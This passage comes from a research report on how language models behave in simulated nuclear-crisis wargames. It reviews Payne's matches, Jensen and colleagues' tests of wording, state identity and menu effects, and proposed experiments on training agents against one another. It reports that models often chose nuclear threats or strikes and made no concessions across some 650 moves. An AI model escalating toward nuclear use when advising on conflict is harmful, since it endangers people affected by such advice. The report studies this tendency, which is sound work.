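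The gap is wider for nuclear moves of any kind, including signals and threats. They made up at least 41 per cent of the moves in Payne's games, compared with 8 to 23 per cent of the answers in the test. The menus do not explain this, because nuclear options were a smaller share of the menu in Payne's games (a third) than in the test (two of five). Something else about the games must have encouraged nuclear moves, perhaps the scenarios, the reward for outbidding the opponent or the opponent's own escalation. The test had no opponent, so we cannot tell from it which of these mattered.

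The study by Jensen and colleagues gives some idea of how much wording matters. They added sentences to the scenarios saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers by at most 8 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. The state's identity mattered more. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect what the models have learned about real states. When they advised China, for example, a quarter of the explanations that the researchers reviewed mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

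Jensen and colleagues also tested whether the menu of options forced models into choices they would not otherwise have made. In a small sample, they added the option "none of the above", and models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all four policy areas, models rejected the menu in 40 answers. At least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of these to what the model had usually chosen from the menu. Of the remaining 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. A menu can therefore distort the results, but this check gives little reason to think it creates most of the escalation.

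The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a single decision varies this much, two games between the same models could easily take different courses, which is another reason not to read much into Payne's single matches. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) points out that the test shows differences between models but cannot determine their causes.

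### What would measure the effect of training

None of these studies of already trained models measures what agents learn from training against one another, because the models' weights never changed. Payne's models adapted to their opponents, but only by using the record of earlier turns, and none of that adaptation carried over after the game ended. Even a match between two copies of a model therefore shows only how its earlier training leads it to act against an opponent with the same training.

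League and Dawson propose to take one fixed model and one scenario, and to vary whether the players have a menu and whether the game gives them an objective. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. It would separate the main explanations that concern the game, but it would still say nothing about training against other agents. For that, researchers would need several versions of the same model:

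- one with no further training;
- one trained in the crisis game against scripted opponents that never change;
- one trained against copies of itself;
- one trained against a mixed pool of other learners.

Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of practice at the game. Comparing the second version with the last two would show what opponents that learn add to that effect. All the trained versions would need the same reward and number of games. Researchers could then test them in unfamiliar crises, with and without a deadline, an objective and a menu. They could also force one side to attack to see whether the other retaliates and when it stops.

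If the reward counted only territory, as victory did in Payne's games, each agent would learn to escalate further than the other, and the result would be known in advance. Each side's reward would also have to include its own losses, so that both do better by avoiding a war. For example, if the disputed land is worth 10 points and each side loses 20 in a nuclear exchange, even a side that wins all the land ends up 10 points worse off than if it had given the land away.

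Training might also miss the peaceful options. Payne's models made no concessions in about 650 moves, so a learning algorithm would have had none to reinforce. Models like these could train for a long time without discovering that a small concession ends a crisis with little loss. Researchers might have to force some concessions during training, as Tran and Yu forced price wars, and see whether the agents keep making them on their own.
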